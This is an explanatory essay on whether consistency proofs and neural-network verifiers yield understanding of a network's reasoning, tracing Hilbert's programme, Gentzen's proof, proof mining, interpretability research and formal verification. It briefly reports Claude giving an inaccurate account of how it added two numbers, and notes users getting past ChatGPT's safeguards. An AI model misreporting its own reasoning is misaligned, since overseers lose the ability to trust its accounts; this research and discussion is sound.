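# Whether formal consistency proofs can give understanding of a neural network's reasoning

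## What consistency, soundness and understanding mean for a trained network

A consistency proof shows that a set of statements can't lead to a contradiction. Logicians began looking for such proofs in the early twentieth century, as part of David Hilbert's programme to secure the foundations of mathematics. Computer scientists now prove theorems about neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. A proof that a network's reasoning is consistent might let people understand that reasoning, or it might only make them trust it more.

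A computer-checked consistency proof would establish that a network will not contradict itself, as the theorem defines contradiction. The proof alone would not guarantee that the network's answers are true, and it might not explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. How much we would gain from it depends on what "consistent", "reasoning" and "understand" mean, and none of these words has an obvious meaning for a trained network.

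### Consistency and truth

A formal system is a precise language with axioms, which are sentences taken as given, and rules of inference, which permit deriving new sentences from earlier ones. For example, one rule permits deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system so that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A computer can therefore check any proof in the system without information about what the sentences are about.

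A set of sentences is consistent if you can't derive both a statement and its negation from it. Logicians care about consistency because, in classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a proof from an inconsistent set is no evidence that its conclusion is true.

Consistency does not secure truth, as a very small theory shows:

- August is the ninth month of the year.
- March is the third month of the year.
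- A year has twelve months, and after the twelfth the count starts again at one.

With ordinary arithmetic, this theory implies that the month six months after August is March, because nine plus six is fifteen, and fifteen less twelve is three. The right answer is February. Yet the theory is consistent, and the proof takes only a few lines. All three of its sentences are true of a calendar in which August and September have swapped names. Rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so everything the theory implies is also true of that calendar. A statement and its negation cannot both be true of it, so the theory never implies both.

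The calendar theory lacks soundness, the property that everything a theory proves is true. A sound theory is always consistent, but a consistent theory can prove false statements. People who verify software and networks also call a checking program a "sound verifier" if it never certifies a property that the network lacks, though it may fail to certify one that the network has. A sound verifier could therefore correctly certify that a network is consistent even when the network's answers are wrong.

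### A function without premises

A trained network is a function from inputs to outputs, determined by a long list of learned numbers called parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit the training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". We can inspect every multiplication a network performs, but it has no list of axioms, and no line of its file reads "August is the eighth month" or "from A and B, infer C".

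The same survey stresses that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. For example, two networks might give the same answers to the 144 questions that ask which month comes one to twelve months after a given month, one by using a memorised table and the other by adding. Every theorem about those answers would then hold for both networks, so no such theorem could show which one is adding. The proofs might still differ, because each would have to work through a different set of parameters. A reader could therefore, in principle, learn something from a proof that the theorem leaves out.

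### Three things that "its reasoning" may mean

When Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it computes the answer through successive layers of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out a large part of this computation in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. The model represents August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

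"Its reasoning" may also mean the statements the network affirms, such as "February comes six months after August". Here a network affirms a statement if it produces it as an answer, or answers "yes" when a user asks whether it is true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats attitudes to statements, especially belief and desire, as central to understanding AI systems, because it is hard to understand such a system without knowing its model of the world and its goals. This view gives a reason to care about consistency, since contradictory beliefs are a poor guide to what a system will do.

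The chain of thought, the text that many language models write before giving an answer, looks the most like reasoning because it consists of sentences in order, linked by words such as "therefore".

A network's internal computation can differ from the statements it affirms and the text it writes. Llama often gets questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal state from wrongly answered month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases it had added correctly but still affirmed a false statement. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described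 the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The reply contains no contradiction, and the method it describes gives the right sum. A proof that the reply is consistent would be correct, but it would be about a procedure that Claude had not used.

Anyone who wants to prove consistency must therefore choose among these and write a specification, the exact mathematical statement of the property to be proved. The internal computation consists of numbers, and only sentences can contradict one another, so the prover needs a rule for translating the numbers into sentences. The theorem is only as informative as that rule. Affirmed statements are already sentences, but the theorem's value still depends on how the specification is worded. Suppose a network affirms that Ann is taller than Bea, that Bea is taller than Cleo, and that Cleo is taller than Ann. None of these statements is the negation of another,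 so the network meets a specification that forbids only affirming a sentence together with its negation. If the specification adds the rules that "taller than" is transitive and that nobody is taller than herself, the three statements yield the contradiction that Ann both is and is not taller than herself.

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. A chatbot that affirms a claim one day and denies it the next does not go on to affirm every sentence, because nothing in the network applies the rules of classical logic without limit to its own past answers. Inconsistency is therefore a less serious fault in a network than in a formal system, and a proof of consistency rules out less for a network.

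### Confidence without understanding

Here, confidence means justified belief that a statement about a network is true, and understanding means grasping why it is true. Someone who understands can explain the statement, predict new cases and say what a change would do. In November 2026, mathematics provided a very pure case of confidence without understanding. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and had no accompanying paper in English. Mathematicians ran several independent checking programs on it within a day. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore,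 2026) reports that the two organisations that announced the result, one of which is responsible for Lean, declared "full confidence" in the proof, although people could not follow the argument.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI's Riemann argument should not count as a proof, since a proof ought to give people insight. That seems too strong, because the checkers established that the hypothesis is true, and it is useful to have a word for what they checked. But the proof does fail to give people insight, which is not true of every machine proof. A month earlier, an AI system had proved a weaker relative of the hypothesis, and human experts unpacked that argument, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

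Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run some tests before they rely on Lean code that an AI wrote. A checker verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people must judge whether that statement captures what they meant. They can do this for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have agreed for generations on what it states, but they have no such agreement on what "this network's reasoning is consistent" means.

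### Understanding as a set of abilities

The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad offers a way to make understanding less vague. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, starts from the fact that mathematicians often prove the same theorem again, which would be pointless if proofs served only to establish truth. One of the examples concerns sums of two squares. Since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², their product, 65, is a sum of two squares as well: 8² + 1². This always happens, and school algebra proves it:

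(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Multiply out both sides and they agree. The proof is beyond doubt, and it leaves the result mysterious.

The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b². Arithmetic works the same way if −i replaces i throughout, and it follows from this symmetry that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, so a product of two such sums is also a norm, and hence a sum of two squares. A reader who understands this argument can extend it without help. If a square root of −2 replaces i, the norm becomes a² + 2b² and the argument still works, so the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². Someone who had only checked the algebra in the original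 proof would have to find a new identity to prove the result for a² + 2b².

Avigad proposes that understanding consists of abilities. Understanding a proof means being able to justify each step, and also being able to find the proof and others like it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1908 that most people do not feel they have understood a proof until they know why its steps come in one order rather than another. The account does not depend on how a brain or a machine produces these abilities.

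Avigad writes about mathematics, but the idea also applies to people who study networks. They understand a piece of a network's reasoning to the extent that they can explain why it gives its outputs, predict its outputs on cases they have not seen, and predict what a given change to the input or the internals would do.

The explanation has to be at the right level. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of an imaginary computer, made of falling dominoes, that tests whether a number is prime. When it tests 641, the dominoes that would signal a divisor never fall. A full record of which domino knocked over which would correctly show that they stayed up because their neighbours never fell, but the useful explanation is that 641 is prime. A printout of every multiplication inside Llama would be unhelpful in the same way.

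An explanation needs to do more than sound right. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams whose explanations of the same model seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a good explanation to be internally consistent and to make testable predictions. The consistency requirement applies to the explanation, not to the network, so a consistent explanation could describe a network that contradicts itself.

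Research on how Llama calculates months is an example of this test. Feucht and colleagues found that the model works out "four months after March" by first adding ordinary numbers, rather than by moving round the circle in which it was already known to represent the months. They trained probes, which are simple readouts of the model's internal state, on plain addition alone, then used them to alter the model's working on months, weekdays and hours. If this account was right, changing the internal sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should turn July into June, and changes of this sort did shift the answers as predicted. They also traced the addition to 28 units in one layer, and switching those off cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

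The understanding is real but partial. The alterations had to be ten times stronger than the natural signal. The researchers were surprised that some experiments raised the probability of an answer exactly 100 too high, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

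A consistency theorem without its proof does worse on the same test. It predicts that no contradiction will turn up in any unseen case, which testing could not establish for an unlimited range of inputs. But it does not predict which answer the network will give or explain why, and it may no longer hold once someone changes the parameters. If consistency proofs do give understanding, it must come from the argument inside the proof.

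### Where the disagreement lies

Some researchers hold that a guarantee is enough for people to rely on a network they do not understand. Others hold that a short proof is a measure of understanding, a view that draws on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024). Others think an explanation need not be a proof at all, and still others would use proofs to check explanations that people have found by other means. The choice among these views depends on what could serve as a network's axioms, whether its written reasoning can be used in their place, what Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out, and how much work such proofs take for networks of a useful size.

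## What consistency proofs gave mathematics

Mathematicians sought consistency proofs to be sure that their methods were safe. The proofs they found did little to change how sure most mathematicians were. But logicians learned to apply the techniques in these proofs to other proofs, and to extract facts that the theorems themselves do not state.

### Finite means for infinite methods

By 1900 much of mathematics depended on treating infinite collections as finished objects. Proofs about the real numbers, for example, refer to all of them at once. Some mathematicians doubted that this was safe. David Hilbert wanted to answer them with a proof that such reasoning could never lead to a contradiction, and he made finding one the second of the 23 open problems he set out for a congress in Paris that year.

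The doubts soon looked more reasonable. In 1902 Bertrand Russell published a contradiction in set theory, the theory of collections. It concerns the collection of all collections that do not contain themselves. If this collection contains itself, then it does not, and if it does not, then it does. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) recounts what followed. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms that blocked the known paradoxes, but he and Hilbert thought this was not enough, because nobody had shown that the axioms were free of new ones. In the 1920s L. E. J. Brouwer led a movement, intuitionism, that rejected much of the reasoning about infinite collections, and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl joined it.

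Hilbert's plan relied on the fact that a proof about infinite collections is itself a finite sequence of symbols, which even people who doubt that infinite collections exist can reason about. He proposed to write mathematics as a formal system and then to prove, by what he called finitary methods, that no sequence of symbols is a proof of a contradiction in that system. He never defined "finitary" exactly, but he gave examples that involve no infinite collections, such as showing that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 by writing two strokes and then three, and comparing the result with three strokes and then two. Hilbert needed to restrict himself to finitary methods because a consistency proof could persuade the critics only if it used methods that they accepted (Zach 2024, *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science*).

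According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, Weyl objected that Hilbert would secure "not truth, but the consistency of analysis" (analysis is the theory behind calculus). The objection is serious because a consistent theory can still give wrong answers, as does one in which August is the ninth month. Hilbert's reply works only for some statements.

### When consistency is enough for truth

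Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For any one number, this is a checkable property: a computer can try every pair of smaller numbers and stop. Now suppose that a theory contains basic arithmetic, which means that it can prove the result of any finite calculation. It may also have axioms about infinite collections that we have no particular reason to believe. If the theory is consistent and proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true, for the following reason:

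1. If the conjecture were false, there would be some particular even number N that is not the sum of two primes.
2. A finite calculation would confirm this, by going through the pairs of numbers that add up to N.
3. The theory contains basic arithmetic, so it would prove "N is not the sum of two primes".
4. The theory also proves that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so it would prove that N is.
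5. The theory would then be inconsistent, which we have assumed it is not.

The argument works for any statement of the form "every number has property P", as long as P is checkable. It doesn't depend on whether the axioms about infinite collections are true. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to be able to use infinite collections without settling whether they exist, with a consistency proof to guarantee that every checkable result was correct.

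Many claims about neural networks have the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. "On every input, the output has property P" is one example, because running a network on one input is a finite calculation. If engineers prove such a claim in a consistent theory, it is true.

A network with consistent opinions can still be wrong about checkable matters. Step 3 requires that the theory get every finite calculation right. The calendar theory has no way to check which month August is, so its error goes uncorrected. A network's affirmed statements would pass step 3 only if the network affirmed the correct result of every calculation, and Llama does not do this even for questions about months.

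The argument also fails for statements that something exists. Suppose a theory proves "some number has property P" when in fact no number does. The theory may also prove that 0 lacks P, that 1 lacks P, and so on for every number. But a proof has finitely many steps, so it can use only finitely many of these facts, and those don't imply "no number has P". The theory can therefore be consistent and still be wrong.

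A consistent theory can have a false axiom. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and logicians can use numbers as codes for its proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. We can therefore add to PA the axiom "some number is the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA" without creating a contradiction, even though this axiom is false.

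Statements that combine "every" and "some" have the same problem. One example is the claim that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two. A counterexample would be a number with no such pairs beyond it, and no finite calculation could confirm that. To trust a proof of this claim, we need to know more than that the theory is consistent, and it would be enough to know that the theory is sound.

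### Gentzen's proof

Gödel's theorem undermined Hilbert's plan. Logicians soon agreed that PA could reproduce all the finitary methods Hilbert's group had been using, so those methods could not prove PA consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a principle that goes beyond PA.

There is a much shorter proof that PA is consistent. The whole numbers satisfy all of PA's axioms, and no statement is both true and false of the whole numbers, so PA never proves a contradiction. Chow (2019), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, points out that this argument is as rigorous as most of mathematics. But it assumes that every statement about the infinite collection of whole numbers, however complicated, is definitely true or definitely false, which is what Hilbert's critics doubted. The proof is also unhelpful as an explanation. Kahle (2015), in *Gentzen’s Consistency Proof in Context*,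 quotes the logician Joseph Shoenfield, who wrote that it "does not even increase our understanding" of the theory, because it only gives back what we put into the axioms.

Gentzen's proof gives a method for rewriting proofs. Suppose someone produces a proof in PA that 0 = 1. It may well use induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. If the proof uses induction to show that every number has property Q, but later needs this only for the number 3, we can remove the induction. We keep the proof that 0 has Q and add the steps from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The new proof is longer but uses simpler methods.

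Gentzen's method makes replacements like this one, and others that remove lemmas with a complicated logical structure. If the rewriting ends, the result is a proof that derives 0 = 1 by simple calculation from true equations. Such a calculation never gives 0 = 1, so there was no proof of 0 = 1 to begin with.

The hard part is to show that the rewriting ends. Removing one complicated step can create many simpler ones, so the proof may keep getting longer. Gentzen needed a measure that decreases with each rewrite even when the proof grows.

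A simple version starts with 2 complicated steps and 5 simple ones, written as (2, 5). On each turn you may lower the second number, or lower the first and replace the second with any number. You could go from (2, 5) to (2, 4), and then to (1, 1,000,000). Nobody can say in advance how many turns this will take, but it must stop, because you can lower the first number only twice, and while the first number stays the same, the second can only go down.

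Proofs in PA can have many levels of complexity, so Gentzen's countdown uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and the pair (2, 5) corresponds to ω·2 + 5. Larger ordinals include ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), and ε₀ (epsilon-nought) is the first ordinal above all such towers. Nobody has to handle an infinite object to use the ordinals below ε₀, because each can be written as a finite string of nested brackets. Chow writes ω as ((())) and ω² as (((),())), and gives a mechanical rule for telling which of two strings is larger.

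Gentzen assigned each proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀ and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be rewritten as another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of these ordinals. Induction up to ε₀ is the principle that no such sequence exists, and it implies that PA is consistent. Chow reports that the rest of Gentzen's argument can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory that makes no reference to infinite sets.

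### How much confidence the proof added

Some very good logicians thought consistency proofs gave mathematics little. Alfred Tarski found Gentzen's proof of the consistency of arithmetic interesting and likely to be fruitful, but said it made that consistency more evident to him only "by an epsilon", the letter mathematicians use for a quantity as small as you like. Weyl is supposed to have joked that Gentzen had used induction up to ε₀ to justify ordinary induction, which goes up only to ω.

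The worry behind both remarks is that the proof relies on assumptions no safer than what it supports. In a 2010 lecture, Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, said he found the existing proofs unconvincing and suggested that someone might find a contradiction in PA. A year later the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a contradiction in an even weaker theory. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found a mistake in the argument. Nelson withdrew it but continued to call the consistency of PA an open problem, 75 years after Gentzen's paper.

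Kahle points out that Weyl's joke is unfair. PA allows induction for any property that its language can express, including ones of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z...", which no calculation can check. Gentzen's induction goes further up the ordinals, but he needed it only for properties without "every" or "some", which a calculation can check. The proof can therefore reassure people who are uneasy about the complicated properties but find it obvious that the countdowns stop. Chow adds that anyone who rejects Gentzen's induction would also have to reject much of the ordinary mathematics that relies on similar inductions.

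This defends the proof against the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that the proof made many people more confident. Most mathematicians who could follow Gentzen's argument, Tarski among them, already had no doubts about PA. Gentzen himself did not claim to have removed every doubt. He wrote that an absolute consistency proof is impossible, because any proof must take some forms of inference for granted and can only show that others are correct if those are. Later proofs that reached the same result by different methods give a better reason for added confidence. Gödel published one in 1958 that uses functions of functions in place of ordinals, and such different methods are unlikely to all go wrong in the same way.

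The case is weaker still for stronger theories. A note to Kahle's chapter quotes the logician Solomon Feferman, who doubted that an analysis of one much stronger system would make anyone noticeably more certain of its consistency, because the technical work was so hard to check. A computer could now check this work, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the principle the proof rests on, and the ordinals involved are far less familiar than those below ε₀.

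### What the method reveals

Georg Kreisel did much to change how logicians saw these results. He thought confidence was the wrong thing to look for in them, and in the 1950s he asked what we learn from a proof by restricted means beyond the truth of the theorem. *Proof mining in metric fixed point theory and ergodic theory* (2009) traces a line of research to this question.

PA can prove that countdowns stop for each ordinal below ε₀, but not for ε₀ itself. So ε₀ measures exactly how far PA's methods reach. Logicians have since found the corresponding ordinals for many other theories and can use them to compare theories that look quite different.

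Consistency proofs also gave mathematicians a way to learn more from proofs of individual theorems. Take a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that A holds", where a computer can check A for any given x and y. If we know only that the statement is true, we can always find y by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, but we have no idea how long the search will take. If PA proves the statement, Zach describes how an extension of Gentzen's method turns the proof into a procedure for computing y and limits how fast y can grow as x increases, though the limit can still allow enormously fast growth.

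Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime is a familiar case in which a proof contains more than its theorem. Given a number n, multiply together all the numbers from 1 to n and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when you divide it by any number from 2 to n, so all its prime factors are larger than n. The theorem states only that a larger prime exists. The proof also shows where to look: for n = 5, there must be one no greater than 1·2·3·4·5 + 1 = 121. (The next prime is in fact 7, so the bound is a loose one.)

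The bound in Euclid's proof is explicit. Kreisel wanted to find bounds in proofs that seem to contain none, such as those that assume no solution exists and derive a contradiction. He called this "unwinding" proofs, and Ulrich Kohlenbach later renamed it "proof mining", according to *Proof Theory* (2017). One early success concerned Roth's theorem, which implies that only finitely many fractions are unusually close, for the size of their denominators, to an irrational number such as the cube root of 2. In 1989 Horst Luckhardt used logical methods to obtain better bounds on the number of these fractions.

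An argument that seems to give no bound can still yield one. Suppose a quantity starts at 0 or above, never falls and never exceeds 1. It must approach some limit, but in general there is no way to compute when it will have nearly stopped rising. We can, however, bound when it will stay almost still for a while. Consider its rise from step 1 to step 10, from step 10 to step 100, from step 100 to step 1,000 and so on. The total rise is at most 1, so fewer than 100 of these stretches can have a rise of more than 0.01, and at least one of the first 100 must have a rise of 0.01 or less. The same reasoning works for any other rule that sets where each stretch ends. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) uses this idea to obtain explicit bounds for the mean ergodic theorem, a result about long-run averages. It first traces the part of a standard proof that gives no numbers to the fact that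 a bounded rising quantity approaches a limit.

If understanding is a set of abilities, these results provide it rather well. Someone who has the bound can predict things that the theorem leaves open. *Proof mining in metric fixed point theory and ergodic theory* notes that explicit bounds often show immediately that a quantity does not depend on some of the inputs, so a mathematician also learns which inputs can change without affecting that quantity.

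But Kreisel's reply has limits. The early successes listed in *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) were years apart. Kreisel worked on a theorem of Littlewood in 1951 and a proof by Artin in 1957, and little more followed until the 1980s. The paper adds that the methods were so complex that leading proof theorists doubted some of the results. Most proof mining today uses techniques from other consistency proofs, such as Gödel's, rather than Gentzen's rewriting. Mining a proof does add to people's understanding, but *Proof Theory* stresses that the work takes a deep understanding of both the logic and the area of mathematics concerned.

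The bounds come from a method for transforming proofs, which a logician can apply to a proof of some other theorem. The statement "PA is consistent" gives no bounds by itself. A consistency proof for a neural network might be valuable in the same way if it included a method for rewriting any piece of the network's reasoning in a simpler form. But Gentzen's method rewrites derivations made of sentences and explicit rules, and a trained network does not come with such derivations.

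### Proofs that nobody takes in

Most proofs have nothing to do with consistency, but they too can leave a gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. The two proofs about sums of two squares are an example. Poincaré described the problem more than a century ago, before computers made it much harder to ignore.

The best-known case is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They listed many small arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them. They also showed that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could always be turned into one of the whole map. This took far more computation than anyone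 could follow by hand.

The proof was controversial. The mathematician William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, thought the controversy came from people wanting to understand the proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true or the proof correct. He compared this with people who, when they first use a computer for mathematics, may print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they didn't want a list of answers.

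Later events give some support to Thurston's reading. Georges Gonthier verified the four-colour theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs in much the same way as Lean. This removed any remaining worry about errors, but the proof still relied on a long list of cases. The problem remained, which suggests that doubt was not the whole of it.

Still, mathematicians do partly understand the four-colour proof. Avigad describes the view of the philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris that understanding a proof means seeing it as carrying out a rational plan and being able to reconstruct how someone could have arrived at it. Mathematicians know the plan of the four-colour proof, but they can't explain why every case on the list works out, except by saying that the computer tried it. Some proofs from automated solvers are even harder to understand, and can take up terabytes.

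Avigad also notes that an ordinary proof would be extremely long if written out in a formal system, and that a single error would ruin it. Mathematicians have nevertheless been very good at recognising correct proofs, which Avigad attributes to their understanding of the proofs. For most of the history of mathematics, then, people became confident in a proof by understanding it. Proof checkers provide another way to become confident that doesn't require anyone to understand the proof.

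AI systems have made this a practical matter. When Avigad was writing in April 2026, they were already producing new results with only modest help from users. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It gave less understanding than the proof of the four-colour theorem, since it came without even an outline of the plan in English. But experts did work out the quasi-Riemann proof, so a proof found by a machine does not have to stay opaque.

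Hilbert would have recognised the kind of certainty that the Riemann proof provides. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number has a certain checkable property. So, by the same argument as for Goldbach's conjecture, the hypothesis is true as long as the checkers worked and Lean's axioms are consistent. Nobody needs to decide whether the axioms' implications about infinite collections are true.

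Kreisel's question applies to the Riemann proof too. Mathematicians do not normally write in a formal system, so logicians must choose how to model a proof before they can mine it. A Lean proof avoids this obstacle because it is already formal. The checkable form of the Riemann hypothesis has no quantity to bound, but some of the lemmas in the proof may well have one, and a logician could try to extract a bound from them. Mining also depends on knowing the mathematics, so somebody would probably have to work out what those lemmas are about first.

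## The view that a guarantee is enough without understanding

Some AI researchers want proofs that give people good reason to trust a neural network. On this view, a proof that the network will never do a certain kind of harm is enough for the people who depend on it, even if nobody can explain how the network works. Similarly, an engineer can give people good reason to trust that a bridge will hold without teaching them a theory of steel.

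Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a research programme based on this view in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want safety-critical AI systems to come with a world model, which is a mathematical description of how their outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory machine may produce, the world model would relate sequences to the diseases they could cause, and the specification would set a limit on the risk. The verifier would prove that the system never approves a sequence whose risk exceeds the limit.

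Proponents of this view mainly argue that testing can't give the assurance that a proof can. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. An attacker can search for the inputs that testers missed, while a proof covers every input.

Understanding the network would be another way to gain assurance, but it may be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than any strategy for playing chess well. It may likewise be easier to write an understandable model of a system's surroundings than to understand the system itself. Another advantage of a proof is that rival companies or governments can each check it without trusting one another.

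The programme requires very little understanding of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and only the top level requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand. They add in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because "humans need not understand the system or proof". People need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which could be a few hundred lines long.

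The example of the bridge user supports this view better than the history of bridges does. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory. Travellers never needed to know the theory, but their safety depended on people who did. For networks, software would do much of the engineers' work under the programme.

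### How a verifier works

Many networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A unit is active when its sum is positive.

A very small network has two inputs and one such unit:

f(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose we want to prove that if a and b are both between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1. The conditions on the inputs and the output together make up the specification.

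The method that needs the least computation is to carry ranges of values through the network. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, b − a lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(b − a) lies between 0 and 1. Adding a, which is at most 1, gives an output of at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows a to be 1 where we add it and 0 where we subtract it.

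*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a better method for large networks, which keeps formulas instead of ranges. It replaces ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most a + (b − a + 1)/2, which simplifies to (a + b + 1)/2 and can't exceed 1.5. This limit is tighter because part of a has cancelled, but the verifier still can't determine whether the property holds.

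It can now split the problem according to whether the unit is active:

- If b is at least a, then ReLU(b − a) is b − a, and the output is a + (b − a) = b.
- If b is less than a, then ReLU(b − a) is 0, and the output is a.

The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. A reader of the proof also learns that the network computes the larger of its two inputs. They can predict that inputs of 64 and 70 will give 70. They can also work out that doubling the unit's contribution would change the output to 2b − a whenever b is larger.

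We could instead run the network on all 4,096 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 63 and find that the output never exceeds 63. This is a valid proof for those pairs, but it doesn't cover inputs such as 64 or 2.5. Someone who studied the 4,096 results might guess that the network computes the maximum, but would need the two cases to be sure.

The same method can make sense of networks with less tidy weights. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives a three-unit network that computes the maximum, then another with the same structure but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. Bollig says it is "less clear" what the second network computes. It outputs 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it appears to compute the maximum with a small error.

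Splitting into cases by which of its three units are active shows when that description fails. For inputs of zero or more, only three of the eight combinations can occur. In two of them, the output is within 1% of the larger input, give or take 0.07. In the third, which occurs when the second input is less than about one eleventh of the first, a unit switches off and the output becomes roughly 1.08 times the first input minus 0.95 times the second. For example, the inputs 100 and 0 give 107.9. The sample outputs don't reveal this error, so the case split adds to our understanding here.

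### What is left when there are millions of cases

To prove the property, the verifier needs to establish only that a and b are both at most 1. It does not need to identify that the small network computes a maximum. The same theorem is also true of a network that always outputs 0.

People can find the insight for themselves when there are two or three cases, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 units per network, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Verifiers don't go through them all, because many units stay active or inactive over the whole range of inputs, and a good bound often settles many cases at once. Difficult problems still leave a great many cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe software that handles up to hundreds of thousands of unresolved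 cases in a single pass on a graphics processor.

A proof with a million branches lists a million regions of the input space, each with a calculation showing that the output stays within its limit there. The proof of the four-colour theorem is also a long list of cases, but its plan is about maps. A verifier's plan is to keep splitting regions until every bound is good enough, which is the same for every network, so knowing it doesn't help anyone understand a particular one.

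A verifier can still provide facts that help people predict what the network will do. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is a specific input that people can study. If the property is true, people can widen the range of inputs until the proof fails, which shows how much variation the network tolerates. But to explain what the network does, they would need a short description of what the million branches have in common, and verifiers don't search for one.

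### What verifiers can handle

Researchers test their verifiers against one another in an annual competition. Eleven teams submitted tools in July 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182.

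| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Limits on the outputs across ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 177 of 200 |
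| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
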